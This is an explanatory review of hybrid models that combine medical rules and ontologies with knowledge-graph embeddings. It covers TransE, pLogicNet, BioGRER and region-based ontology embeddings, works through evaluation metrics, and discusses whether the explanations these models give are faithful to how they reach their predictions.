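# Combining Medical Rules with Knowledge-Graph Embeddings: Effects on Accuracy and Interpretability

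## Medical rules, knowledge graphs and embeddings

A computer can store medical knowledge as rules or as embeddings. A medical rule is an if-then statement over medical facts, such as "if a patient has a symptom that indicates a disease, suggest that disease". An embedding is a vector of numbers, learned from a large collection of known facts, that represents a disease, drug, symptom or patient. People can read rules but not vectors, though vectors work better with very large collections of facts and often predict better. Hybrid models, also commonly called neuro-symbolic models, combine explicit rules with learned vectors or neural networks. Their designers hope to get the accuracy of vectors while keeping the readability of rules.

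That hope matters most in diagnosis, where a doctor has to answer for the decision and has good reason to ask what it is based on. Much of the published work, however, addresses other tasks. In *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, DeLong, Fernández Mir and colleagues (2023) single out drug repositioning, the search for new uses of approved drugs, as a prominent task in the field. A method that finds drug uses well may not diagnose well, so it matters which task a result comes from.

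### One patient, five facts

Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, use an example small enough to follow by hand. Alice has a fever. Fever can indicate flu or tuberculosis. Alice has been in contact with Bob, and Bob has a diagnosis of flu. A knowledge graph stores such facts as triples, each made of an entity, a relation and another entity:

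- (Alice, has symptom, fever)
- (fever, indicates, flu)
- (fever, indicates, tuberculosis)
- (Alice, in contact with, Bob)
- (Bob, diagnosed with, flu)

Drawn on paper, this would be five dots joined by labelled arrows. Real medical graphs have the same form but are much bigger. DeLong and colleagues count 47,031 entities and about 2.25 million triples in Hetionet, which links genes, compounds and diseases, and a graph built for COVID-19 research has more than 24 million triples. None of the five graphs they list includes patients, so a program must connect Alice's record to a graph before it can diagnose her.

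All such graphs are incomplete, so they are usually read under the open-world assumption. As Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, this means that a missing triple may be true or false. The graph has no triple that gives Alice a diagnosis, but that does not mean she is well.

A rule can fill the gap. In the notation that logicians use, the conclusion stands on the left and the conditions on the right:

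diagnosed with(x, y) ← has symptom(x, z) ∧ indicates(z, y)

The letters are variables and ∧ means "and". To apply the rule, a program looks for entities to replace the letters so that every condition on the right becomes a triple in the graph. This works with Alice for x, fever for z and either flu or tuberculosis for y, so the rule yields two new triples, one for each disease. The result amounts to a short differential diagnosis, an unranked list of diseases to check.

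Wang and colleagues set a longer rule beside it:

diagnosed with(x, y) ← has symptom(x, z) ∧ indicates(z, y) ∧ in contact with(x, w) ∧ diagnosed with(w, y)

When w is Bob, the two extra conditions hold for flu but fail for tuberculosis, because the graph has no triple recording that Bob has tuberculosis. The rule therefore yields only flu. Four identifiable triples support this conclusion, and it no longer follows if the contact with Bob is deleted. The shorter rule is not medically wrong, but it would misdescribe a model that predicts flu for Alice and not tuberculosis. Wang and colleagues study this kind of mismatch between rules and model, which logicians analyse as a failure of soundness or completeness.

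Rules often have a number attached, such as a confidence or a weight. A rule's confidence is the fraction of cases meeting its conditions in which its conclusion also holds. If Alice has only flu, the shorter rule has a confidence of 1/2 on this small graph and the longer one has a confidence of 1/1. A rule's weight is a learned number that sets how much the rule counts in a model, and it need not be a probability.

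Molecular biology uses rules of the same form. DeLong and colleagues give the rule that if X activates Y and Y activates Z, then X increases the activity of Z. In one common signalling chain, for example, Raf activates MEK and MEK activates ERK, so Raf increases the activity of ERK. A well-formed rule can still be false. For example, if one protein binds a second and the second binds a third, the first does not necessarily bind the third.

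Some rules come from experts, some from programs that search a graph for regular patterns, and others from an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of classes and the logical relations between them. A medical example is SNOMED CT, which the British health service uses to harmonise codes across its computer systems. DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, suggest thinking of ontologies as data schemas for knowledge graphs. The ontology defines what kinds of things there are, and the graph records particular facts about them. If the ontology classifies flu as a viral infection and the graph records that Bob has flu, a reasoner (a program that derives logical consequences) can add that Bob has a viral infection.

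### The same facts as vectors

In 2013 Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced TransE, one of the simplest methods for embedding a knowledge graph. TransE gives every entity a point in space and every relation a displacement. If the triple (h, r, t) holds, then starting at h and moving by r should land close to t. The distance between the landing point and t is the score, and a small distance means a plausible triple:

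d = ‖h + r − t‖

Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Put Alice at (0, 0) and let the relation "diagnosed with" be the displacement (1, 1). The landing point is (1, 1). Flu lies at (1, 0.9) and tuberculosis at (0.4, 1.6), so

- flu: √(0² + 0.1²) = 0.1
- tuberculosis: √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85

The model gives the user only a ranking, with flu first. Neither fever nor Bob appears in the calculation. The coordinates in this example are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. Bordes and colleagues used 20 or 50 numbers per entity in their experiments, and their training procedure keeps every entity vector at length 1, a condition this example omits.

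Training decides where the points go. The program takes a true triple, say (Bob, diagnosed with, flu), and replaces one end with a random entity to make a corrupted one, say (Bob, diagnosed with, tuberculosis). It then computes a loss:

loss = max(0, γ + d(true) − d(corrupted))

The designer chooses the margin γ. With Bob at (0.1, −0.1), the true triple has a distance of 0.1 and the corrupted one a distance of 0.99, so a margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.11. To reduce the loss, the program adjusts the vectors slightly, moving flu closer to Bob's landing point and tuberculosis further away, and repeats this over the whole graph. The corrupted triple may in fact be true, since nobody has checked that Bob is free of tuberculosis. Hoyt and colleagues point out that the method labels some unknown triples false because the graph contains no false ones.

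In this arrangement Alice and Bob lie close together, possibly because of their contact. If the displacement for "in contact with" is short, training draws their two points together, so a disease near Bob's landing point is also near Alice's. The vectors may therefore rank flu first for much the same reason as the longer rule does, but we can't tell from the pair of numbers (0, 0).

The geometry also has limits that rules do not share. Fever indicates both flu and tuberculosis, but TransE adds the same displacement to the same starting point for each, so a single resulting point has to be near both diseases. They are about 0.92 apart in the example, so no point can be closer than 0.46 to both. *Composing Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Word Embeddings* (2019) describes TransE as unsuitable for such one-to-many relations and lists successors, such as TransH, that address the problem by transforming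 the entity vectors first.

### Why researchers joined the two

Medicine had rule-based programs decades before it had embeddings. MYCIN, a 1972 program that advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis, had about 500 rules, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*. It asked the physician questions, listed the possible bacteria with a confidence level and reasons for each, and recommended drugs. The confidence levels were "certainty factors", a scale devised for the program, not probabilities. Many programs of this type could print a trace of the rules they had applied, according to *Interval Coded Scoring*, a paper on medical scoring systems. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, reported that MYCIN, when used as intended, did better than medical students, interns and practising physicians and about as well as specialists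 in bacterial disease.

Even so, MYCIN never went into production use, and the reasons McCarthy collected from experts are the standard arguments against hand-written rules. Some thought it would be acceptable if somebody kept its knowledge up to date. Legionnaires' disease, for example, was understood only after the program was finished, and MYCIN responded to an unfamiliar bacterium with "unrecognized response". Others objected that the program could not detect its own limits. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that the drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. He called such systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually cannot recognise when they are outside it.

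Hand-written rules also take a lot of work. INTERNIST-I, a program for diagnosis across internal medicine, had taken fifteen person-years by 1982, with medical students doing much of the data entry, according to LIMSWiki's *INTERNIST I*. By some reports, it then covered 70 to 80 per cent of possible diagnoses in the specialty.

Embeddings tend to scale better than rules but are harder to interpret. TransE needs one vector per entity and one per relation, and Bordes and colleagues trained it on a million entities and more than 17 million triples of general knowledge without hand-written rules. In their general survey, DeLong and colleagues report that rule-based methods do not always match the accuracy of embeddings and often slow down badly on large graphs, while the best embedding methods tend to be black boxes. In their biomedical survey, they explain that clinicians therefore cannot see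 whether a prediction has reliable grounds, and that patterns caused by race or gender imbalances in the training data can go unnoticed.

*Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by some two dozen researchers in the field, makes a current case for combining symbolic knowledge with machine learning. The researchers want systems that learn from data but remain transparent and controllable. They present hybrid models as a complement to large language models, which they consider weak in reliability, transparent explanation and reproducibility. They concede that hybrid systems are harder to build than systems using either approach alone, and that gaps in the medical knowledge leave gaps in the explanations. Neither concession addresses whether the explanations a system does give are correct.

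### Where the rules enter

The answer depends heavily on how a hybrid model uses its rules. DeLong and colleagues sort the methods for knowledge graphs into three classes.

Logically-informed embedding first applies the rules, then adds their conclusions to the graph and trains vectors on the enlarged graph. The shorter of Alice's two rules would add both flu and tuberculosis as if they were known diagnoses, and TransE would train on both. Some methods repeat these steps several times, using the vectors' most and least probable predictions to revise the graph. Either way, the final answer comes from the vectors. DeLong and colleagues conclude that the simple two-step versions have the same black-box limitation as any other embedding.

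Embedding with logical constraints applies the rules during training and leaves the graph unchanged. For instance, the designer might add a penalty to the loss whenever the vectors make a rule's conditions plausible but its conclusion implausible. The rules are not used after training, and the trained model is a set of numbers. DeLong and colleagues rate this class weakest for interpretability because its methods need not show why the model preferred one prediction to another.

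In rule learning, the model learns the rules, or the weights on rules that somebody supplied, and uses them to predict. Some of these systems let a user see which rules contributed to a prediction and which mattered most, and DeLong and colleagues judge this class the most interpretable. But they caution that DRUM's developers found that an earlier rule-learning system, Neural LP, learned high confidences for incorrect rules.

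The classification covers methods that reason over graphs. Medicine also has hybrid systems that apply rules to the output of an image-analysis neural network, and systems whose network architecture comes from rules or ontologies.

### What counts as a correct diagnosis

Models treat diagnosis as either link prediction or classification, and each task has its own measures of accuracy. In link prediction, the model ranks possible missing triples by estimated plausibility, and a diagnosis is a missing link from a patient to a disease, as in Alice's case. In classification, the model assigns a label to a patient's record. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe a network that learns to detect fluid around the lung from a chest X-ray, alongside an illustrative rule that an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm together indicate the condition. In another of their examples, a network makes predictions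 from the sequence of diagnosis codes in a patient's health record.

To test link prediction, the tester hides the end of a known triple, has the model score every candidate, and notes the rank of the true answer. Suppose three hidden answers rank 1, 3 and 12. For classification, suppose a model scores two sick patients 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. These examples give the following values for the four measures that recur in this literature.

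| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Hits@10 | share of true answers ranked in the top ten | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) | average of 1 divided by the rank | (1 + 1/3 + 1/12)/3 ≈ 0.47 |
| AUC | chance that a random sick patient scores above a random healthy one | 5 of 6 pairs ≈ 0.83 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision (share of flagged patients who are sick) and recall (share of sick patients flagged), at a chosen cutoff | cutoff 0.5: 2 × (0.5 × 0.5)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 |

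F1 depends on the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 0.35 gives a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8 for the same scores. AUC needs no cutoff because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves AUC at 0.83, so a good AUC is not evidence that a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of disease.

AUC and F1 are poorly suited to link prediction because they need known negatives. Without them, Hoyt and colleagues explain, testers would have to label unknown triples false at random, which biases the result. Ranking metrics also have limitations. Hits@10 measures only whether the true answer is in the top ten, so it treats rank 11 the same as rank 11,000, and first place the same as tenth. Ignoring order within the top ten may suit a laboratory with ten drugs to test, but it is less suitable for a doctor with one patient. Other true answers can also push down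 the one being tested. If the hidden triple is (fever, indicates, tuberculosis), a model that ranks flu first has not made a mistake. Bordes and colleagues therefore proposed "filtered" ranking, which removes the other known true triples from the list before counting the rank.

The size of the graph also affects scores. Random guessing scores about 0.71 on Hits@10 with 14 candidates, but about 0.0002 when all 47,031 entities of Hetionet are candidates. Hoyt and colleagues found that an embedding model called TuckER had a better MRR on a benchmark with 14 entities than on a far larger one, but that the order reversed once they corrected for chance. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) describes a procedure that ranks the true link against only a chosen number of negative samples, so the same model can score high or low depending on that number. Comparing a hybrid model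 with a plain embedding therefore seldom makes sense unless both are tested on the same graph with the same candidates.

### Four things that "interpretable" can mean

Accuracy has agreed formulas, but "interpretable" can refer to several different properties, and claims about hybrid models often switch between them. Suppose a system ranks Alice's diagnoses with the TransE vectors above and prints the shorter rule, with her fever filled in, next to "flu".

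The explanation is readable, meaning a person can follow the sentence, and plausible, meaning it looks right to an expert. An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the other. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people and found no evidence for the common assumption among computer scientists that people prefer shorter rules.

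The explanation is not faithful, because it does not match what the model computed. The system measured two distances and never applied the rule, which would have given tuberculosis exactly the same support as flu. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has serious consequences. Their paper is about language-processing software, but its distinctions apply directly here. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) similarly warns that such an explanation can deceive medical users about why a model behaves as it does.

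An explanation can help people do their work better without being faithful, that is, without showing how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answer. Better user performance therefore does not prove faithfulness, and neither does expert approval, since experts can judge only whether the reasoning looks right.

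This makes faithfulness the hardest of the four to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats it as an open validation problem, because researchers test it through indirect proxies whose results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable for complex models and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. They also hold that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified, a step that is tempting to skip with hybrid models. Rule-based programs like MYCIN had strong grounds for the claim because the rules in the trace were the ones the program had run, whereas a hybrid model has other components that could be producing its output.

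### The argument for hybrid models

With these distinctions in place, the case for using hybrid models in diagnosis comes down to four premises:

1. A clinician can read the rules.
2. The prediction follows from those rules.
3. The numbers attached to the rules and predictions mean what a reader takes them to mean.
4. A clinician can use the rules and numbers to catch the model's errors.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, at least while the rules are few and short. The second is a claim of faithfulness, and whether it holds depends on the system's design. It is false for a system that prints a rule beside a TransE ranking, but a rule-learning model is much more likely to satisfy it.

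The third premise can fail even when the second holds. A number next to a rule might be a confidence, a weight or a truth degree, which is a value from 0 to 1 for how far a statement counts as true in logics that allow partial truth. DeLong and colleagues illustrate one kind of weighted logic with a rule of weight 1.3, which cannot be a probability, but a weight of 0.7 could easily be mistaken for one. The model's final score also can't be reliably read as a probability unless it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the cases scored at 80 per cent turn out positive.

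The fourth premise is the one that matters to a patient, and it depends on the second. Suppose a laboratory corrects Bob's diagnosis from flu to tuberculosis, but nobody updates the graph. A doctor who sees the longer rule next to Alice's suggested flu diagnosis can notice that it relies on Bob's old diagnosis and reconsider. A distance of 0.1 alone would not prompt this. But if the vectors produced the ranking and the rule had no effect on it, correcting Bob's triple would remove the explanation and leave flu at the top of the list.

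## Using rules to train knowledge-graph embeddings

Rules can influence a ranking that comes entirely from vectors because they can shape those vectors during training. Researchers do this in four main ways: they add the rules' conclusions to the graph before training, penalize the model for breaking a rule, alternate between training the vectors and the rule weights, or replace TransE's points with regions of space that mirror an ontology. Most medical tests of these methods concern links among drugs, genes, proteins and diseases. One concerns how lung cancers respond to treatment, which is closer to clinical practice but is not diagnosis.

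### Adding derived facts to the graph

In *Neuro-symbolic representation learning on biological knowledge graphs*, Alshahrani, Khan and colleagues (2017) built a graph of 7,855,737 triples from databases of drugs, proteins, diseases and side effects. They linked it to the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary of gene functions, and the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms. After running the ELK reasoner over the graph, they added the 5,616,273 triples it derived. They call the method Walking RDF and OWL, after two standard languages for graphs and ontologies.

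The individual derivations are simple. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) lists five inference patterns for EL, a restricted logic suited to large biomedical ontologies. One is that if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. In SNOMED CT, for example, diabetes mellitus is a disease and a disease is a clinical finding, so diabetes mellitus is a clinical finding (*Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries*, 2025). Similarly, in the graph that Alshahrani and colleagues built, a gene with a specific function also receives every more general function above it. For EL ontologies, ELK derives "every C is a D" exactly when the ontology entails it. *Moose* (2026) restates this theorem with a machine-checked proof. The new triples are therefore as reliable as the ontology and the data behind them.

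Next, a program takes random walks through the enlarged graph and records the entities and relations along each one. On Alice's graph, one walk would give "Alice, has symptom, fever, indicates, flu". The program treats each walk as a sentence and passes it to Word2Vec, which gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Finally, for each relation, a simple classifier uses the vectors of two entities to estimate whether that relation links them.

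To test the method, Alshahrani and colleagues hid a fifth of the links of one type, reran the reasoner on the remaining graph, and retrained. They then measured how well the classifier distinguished the hidden links from random entity pairs of the same types. The table gives the AUC with and without the derived triples.

| Link | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| drug to disease it treats | 0.79 | 0.83 |
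| drug to target protein | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| drug to side effect | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| gene to disease | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| protein to protein | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| gene to phenotype | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| disease to phenotype | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| gene to function | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Reasoning added five million correct triples but did not reliably improve the predictions. It helped most with drug uses and did the most harm with gene functions. Predictions mostly got worse for links that end in an ontology class, although these are the links the reasoner had enriched, possibly because the derived triples tie many genes to the same few general functions, which makes the genes' vectors harder to tell apart.

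Rivas, Collarana and colleagues used rules about drug interactions to predict how lung cancers respond to treatment. In *A neuro-symbolic system over knowledge graphs for link prediction* (2024), they took 548 drug combinations from patient records at a Madrid hospital. Of these, 149 had an effective response (complete response or stable disease) and 399 had a low response (partial response or progression). The task was to predict the link from each combination to its response.

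When patients take several drugs, the drugs can interact. Rivas and colleagues took the known interactions from DrugBank, a drug database, and wrote rules to derive more. One rule, simplified, is that if drug A raises the level of drug B, and B raises the level of drug C, then A raises the level of C. The corresponding rule for falling levels is harder to defend. It concludes that if A lowers B, and B lowers C, then A lowers C, but having less B should leave more C.

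The rules enlarged the graph from 5,630 triples to 6,675. The researchers trained eleven embedding models on the original graph, the enlarged graph, and a control graph with the same number of extra links placed at random. All eleven did best on the enlarged graph, and the random links gave the worst results. The best model was TransH, a successor to TransE. That makes sense, because TransE would have to place all 399 low-response combinations near a single point.

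The control shows that it matters where the new links go and that a denser graph is not enough, but it does not show that the derived interactions are real. The rules added interactions to 23.1 per cent of the low-response combinations but only 10.7 per cent of the effective ones, and most low-response combinations contained more drugs to begin with. The rules could therefore have helped a model simply by identifying patients on many drugs, who may also have been the sickest.

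Users of such a system can see why a triple is in the graph. For example, a derived interaction comes from two DrugBank entries and a rule. But the model computes its response scores from vectors, so users cannot see why it predicts a low response. Deleting a mistaken triple does not change that score until someone retrains the model.

### Penalising broken rules

A designer can also leave the graph alone and put the rules into the loss. This requires a way of measuring how badly a set of vectors breaks a rule. The usual solution is fuzzy logic, in which statements have truth degrees and, as DeLong and colleagues explain, "and" and "implies" change their meaning to match. In the common product form, the truth degree of "a and b" is a·b, and for a rule it is

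truth(a implies b) = a·b − a + 1

For the rule "if a patient has viral pneumonia, the patient has pneumonia", suppose the current vectors give the condition a truth degree of 0.9 and the conclusion 0.3. The rule's truth degree is then (0.9 × 0.3) − 0.9 + 1 = 0.37. This is 0.63 below full truth, so the program adds 0.63 to the loss.

The same penalty can be written as a·(1 − b), where a is the condition's score and b is the conclusion's, so it is large only when a is high and b is low. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, raising b by 0.1 reduces the penalty by 0.09, while lowering a by 0.1 reduces it by 0.07. Training does both, so the model will score pneumonia as more plausible and viral pneumonia as less plausible. If a test has confirmed viral pneumonia, the ordinary loss on known triples counteracts the second change. If nothing else keeps the condition's score high, the model can satisfy the rule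 by always scoring the condition as implausible.

Rules with exceptions should carry a smaller penalty. Both conditions of Alice's shorter rule are fully true for tuberculosis, so a conclusion scored at 0.2 would incur a penalty of 0.8 and training would push tuberculosis up her ranking. A designer can multiply the penalty by the rule's confidence, which is 1/2 on her small graph, reducing it to 0.4.

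The rules are not visible in the trained embeddings. In two systems of this type, R2N and QLogicE, users cannot even inspect the logical relations that guided the training, which DeLong and colleagues regard as a limit on the systems' use in biomedicine. A tester can still compute a and b for new cases and count how often the model breaks the rule. This measures the model's behaviour but does not explain individual predictions.

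### Training vectors and rule weights in turn

A fixed penalty assumes that somebody already knows how far to trust each rule. Qu and Tang (2019), in *Probabilistic Logic Neural Networks for Reasoning*, let the data decide. Their model, pLogicNet, joins embeddings to a Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight and each possible state of the graph a probability:

p(state) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ w·n)

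Here w is a rule's weight, n is the number of instances of the rule that hold in that state, and Z scales the probabilities to add up to 1. An instance is the rule with real entities in place of the letters, and it fails only when its conditions are true and its conclusion is false. Exact calculation is usually infeasible because even 20 unknown triples allow over a million states. pLogicNet therefore uses vectors to estimate each unknown triple separately, and trains in two alternating steps.

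As an invented example, suppose the shorter of Alice's two rules has a weight of 1 and the longer has a weight of 2. If everything else stays fixed, the probability of a conclusion is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the total weight of the rule instances supporting it. Only the shorter rule supports tuberculosis, so s is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Both rules support flu, so s is 3 and the probability is 0.95.

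In the first step, the program turns these probabilities into training examples for the vectors. With a cutoff of 0.8, flu becomes a true example and tuberculosis a false one. In the second step, the program uses the vectors to correct the rules. Suppose the vectors now give flu 0.9 and tuberculosis 0.2. These figures differ from the rules' figures by −0.05 for flu and −0.53 for tuberculosis. Both differences count against the shorter rule, which loses much of its weight, while only the small one counts against the longer rule. The two steps then repeat, and Qu and Tang's model settled after two or three rounds.

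The rule-based predictions also depend on the vectors. The longer rule could support tuberculosis too if Bob had it, but the graph does not record whether he does. When a rule needs an unknown triple like this one, pLogicNet randomly samples whether it is true, using the probability estimated from the vectors.

Qu and Tang tested two versions of pLogicNet. The plain version makes its final predictions with the vectors alone, while the starred version, pLogicNet\*, adds a weighted rule score, set to 0.5 for triples that no rule reaches. On FB15k, a benchmark of general knowledge, TransE ranked the right answer first 64.5 per cent of the time, the plain version 71.4 per cent, and the starred version 81.2 per cent. On WN18RR, a benchmark of relations between words, the figures were 1.3, 1.5 and 39.8 per cent, so nearly all the gain came from adding the rule score and very little from using rules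 to train the vectors. On a third benchmark, FB15k-237, all three scored between 22.9 and 23.7 per cent. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2024) later combined Markov logic and embeddings with the same kind of alternating training.

*Biomedical Knowledge Graph Refinement with Embedding and Logic Rules* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to medicine with BioGRER, a model meant to address errors in graphs that software had compiled from the COVID-19 literature. Some of its rules support a triple and others oppose it. For each triple, BioGRER multiplies each rule's weight by the number of instances that apply, adds the results for the supporting rules, subtracts those for the opposing rules, and converts the total, s, to a probability with the same 1/(1 + e^(−s)) formula.

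One opposing rule, which Zhao and colleagues call a block rule, rejects a false triple that every embedding model in the comparison accepted. The MKRN3 gene produces the MKRN3 protein, which interacts with another protein, NPTX1. The rule correctly concludes that the MKRN3 gene does not produce NPTX1, which comes from a gene on another chromosome. The models probably made this mistake because the vectors of interacting proteins lie close together, so whatever is true of one seems plausible for the other.

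For the main test, Zhao and colleagues used a sample of 3,000 entities and 376,505 links and added random false triples. They checked 100 of these by hand and found no support for 97. The models had to find the false triples in a set of 5,000 false and 5,000 true ones. A separate test asked them to restore missing links. All results are percentages.

| Model | Where rules act | Precision on false triples | Recall on false triples | Missing link ranked first |
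|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | nowhere | 6.8 | 8.1 | 3.8 |
| CHEEP | rule patterns alone | 99.7 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| NNE-AER | constraints on the vectors | 8.6 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| RUGE | soft rules during training | 9.3 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| pLogicNet | alternating training | 9.8 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| BioGRER | alternating training | 67.2 | 28.3 | 6.3 |
| BioGRER\* | training and final score | 75.1 | 29.2 | 6.5 |

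The rule-only system was almost always right but seldom had a rule to apply. Nearly all of BioGRER's advantage came from the block rules. Its precision fell to 9.8 per cent with only supporting rules, but was 70.2 per cent with only block rules. Rules that forbid something seem more useful here than rules that suggest something, at least for cleaning a graph.

There is reason for some caution about the size of the gap. On a set that is half false, flagging triples at random would give a precision of 50 per cent, so the embedding baselines did far worse than chance. This could happen if the graph used to train the vectors already contained the false triples, because the models would have learned to accept them. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. The gain on missing links, from 3.8 to 6.3 per cent, is smaller but easier to trust.

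DeLong and colleagues count BioGRER as interpretable because it shows the user its rules and their weights. This fits BioGRER\*, where the rules are part of the final score, but it overstates how interpretable plain BioGRER is, because its final score comes only from vectors. The rules in plain BioGRER label some of the triples that the vectors later score, which connects them to the vectors more closely than a general penalty would. But the visible weights belong to the rule component, whose scores may differ from those of the vectors. Testing whether a particular rule was responsible for a prediction would require removing the rule and retraining the model.

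### Rules that simple vectors cannot represent

Training can only teach a rule that the embedding model can represent. TransE, the default in both pLogicNet and BioGRER, can satisfy some ordinary rules only by giving different entities the same vector. Suppose it fits the facts perfectly, so that every true triple has a distance of zero. "Interacts with" is symmetric, so adding its displacement r must lead from protein x to protein y and also from y back to x. This is possible only if r is zero, which puts all interacting proteins at one point. "Is a" is transitive: viral pneumonia is a pneumonia, pneumonia is a lung disease, and viral pneumonia is therefore a lung disease. One step and two steps must then end at the same point, so r is again zero and the three classes coincide.

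TransE handles the longer of Alice's rules even worse, because it cannot require both fever and contact with a flu patient without also treating either one as enough. In a perfect fit, the path from Alice through fever to flu must end at the same point as the path from Alice through Bob to flu. If the rule's conclusion also holds, "diagnosed with" must lead directly from Alice to flu. Since it also leads from Bob to flu, Alice and Bob must be at the same point, which makes "in contact with" a displacement of zero. The model would then assign each person's diagnoses to their contacts, including Bob's broken leg to Alice. It would also accept the shorter rule, because "has symptom" followed by "indicates" now equals "diagnosed with".

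Real models tolerate small distances, so they represent these rules only approximately, without collapsing completely. DistMult has a different limitation. It multiplies the vectors for the two entities and the relation, and the result is the same if the entities are swapped, so it cannot distinguish "flu causes fever" from "fever causes flu". Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, cite an analysis showing that common embedding geometries cannot capture even simple sets of rules.

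### Classes as boxes and balls

Ontology embeddings avoid some of these problems by representing each class as a region instead of a point. "Every viral pneumonia is a pneumonia" then means that one region lies inside another. For example, pneumonia could be a ball centred at (0, 0) with radius 2, and viral pneumonia a ball centred at (0.5, 0) with radius 1. The smaller ball is inside the larger because 0.5 + 1 is less than 2. If the smaller ball were centred at (1.5, 0), it would stick out by 0.5, and the program would add that amount to the loss. Nesting is transitive, so if pneumonia lies inside lung disease, viral pneumonia does too, and the classes can keep distinct embeddings.

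Boxes suit definitions that use "and", such as "viral pneumonia is whatever is both a pneumonia and a viral infection", because the overlap of two boxes is itself a box, which is not true of balls. Ontologies also define classes through relations. SNOMED CT, for example, defines a disorder of the endocrine system as a disease whose finding site is a structure of the endocrine system. ELEmbeddings, a ball-based method, handles such relations by shifting the ball, much as TransE shifts a point. According to *Language Models as Ontology Encoders* (2025), most geometric methods work with EL, because a program can rewrite any EL ontology as a list of short statements in a few fixed forms. Each form then gets its own term in the loss.

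If the loss reaches zero, every statement in the ontology is true of the regions, and so is everything that follows from those statements. Researchers in this area call such an embedding "faithful", a term that describes how the regions relate to the ontology, not whether the embedding explains a prediction. Ordinary training may stop short of zero. *BoxLitE* (2026), a box method for a different family of ontologies, uses convex optimisation, in which training cannot get stuck at a second-best solution. Even at zero, the regions may satisfy statements that nobody intended. For example, the loss may let the ball for fungal pneumonia drift inside the one for viral pneumonia unless the ontology declares the two classes disjoint.

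The zero-loss guarantee also does little to constrain how the model ranks new statements, which is what people want embeddings for. Mashkova and Hoehndorf sort candidate statements into three groups. Entailed statements follow from the ontology, such as "viral pneumonia is a lung disease". Contradictory statements conflict with it, such as "viral pneumonia is a fungal pneumonia" when the ontology separates the two. The rest are undetermined, such as "viral pneumonia is a seasonal disease" when the ontology has nothing on seasons. A good model should rank entailed statements first, then undetermined ones, then contradictory ones. The strictest of their four criteria also orders the undetermined statements by counting the possible worlds in which each one holds. In their worked example, an ontology allows 576 small worlds and a candidate statement holds in 425 of them, so its score is 0.74.

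The tests covered seven models, including four that use balls or boxes, on a small ontology about pizza and a slice of the Gene Ontology with roughly a thousand classes. No model met the criteria throughout, even those with good ranking accuracy. The main cause is that training still counts random unrecorded statements as false, so it treats plausible discoveries the same as impossibilities. Using real contradictions as the false examples improved the ordering but reduced ranking accuracy. The Gene Ontology test covered only some of the statement forms, so the result is firmer for simple "every A is a B" statements than for the rest.

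Of the four approaches, this one produces the most interpretable vectors. For example, a user can check whether the region for viral pneumonia lies inside the region for pneumonia. But for statements that the ontology entails, the reasoner ELK already gives the exact answer and a derivation. The regions are useful for statements that the ontology leaves undetermined, and for those the user again gets only a score.

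### Consistency without a trace

DeLong and colleagues argue that built-in knowledge saves a model from relearning what biologists already know and steers it towards patterns that make biological sense. They add that rules can supply extra examples of rare diseases, for which data are scarce. On this view, a doctor benefits from a model that is consistent with known medicine, even without seeing how it reached a prediction.

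The argument is reasonable, and it is easier to test than claims about explanation, because checking consistency requires only the model's predictions and a reasoner. The results so far are mixed. Block rules helped BioGRER reject impossible triples, but none of the seven models that Mashkova and Hoehndorf tested reliably ranked contradictions at the bottom. Training with rules encourages consistency but does not ensure it. A simpler remedy is to discard any prediction that violates the ontology, as some systems do. This filtering would also help where embeddings propose links for experts to check, and unlike a penalty in the loss, it can show which statement a rejected prediction violated.

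For diagnosis, however, consistency with medical rules removes only the easy errors, because a wrong diagnosis is usually still medically possible. Flu and tuberculosis are both consistent with everything recorded about Alice, so a model could follow every rule in SNOMED CT and still rank the wrong one first.

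## Using rules to guide paths through a medical graph

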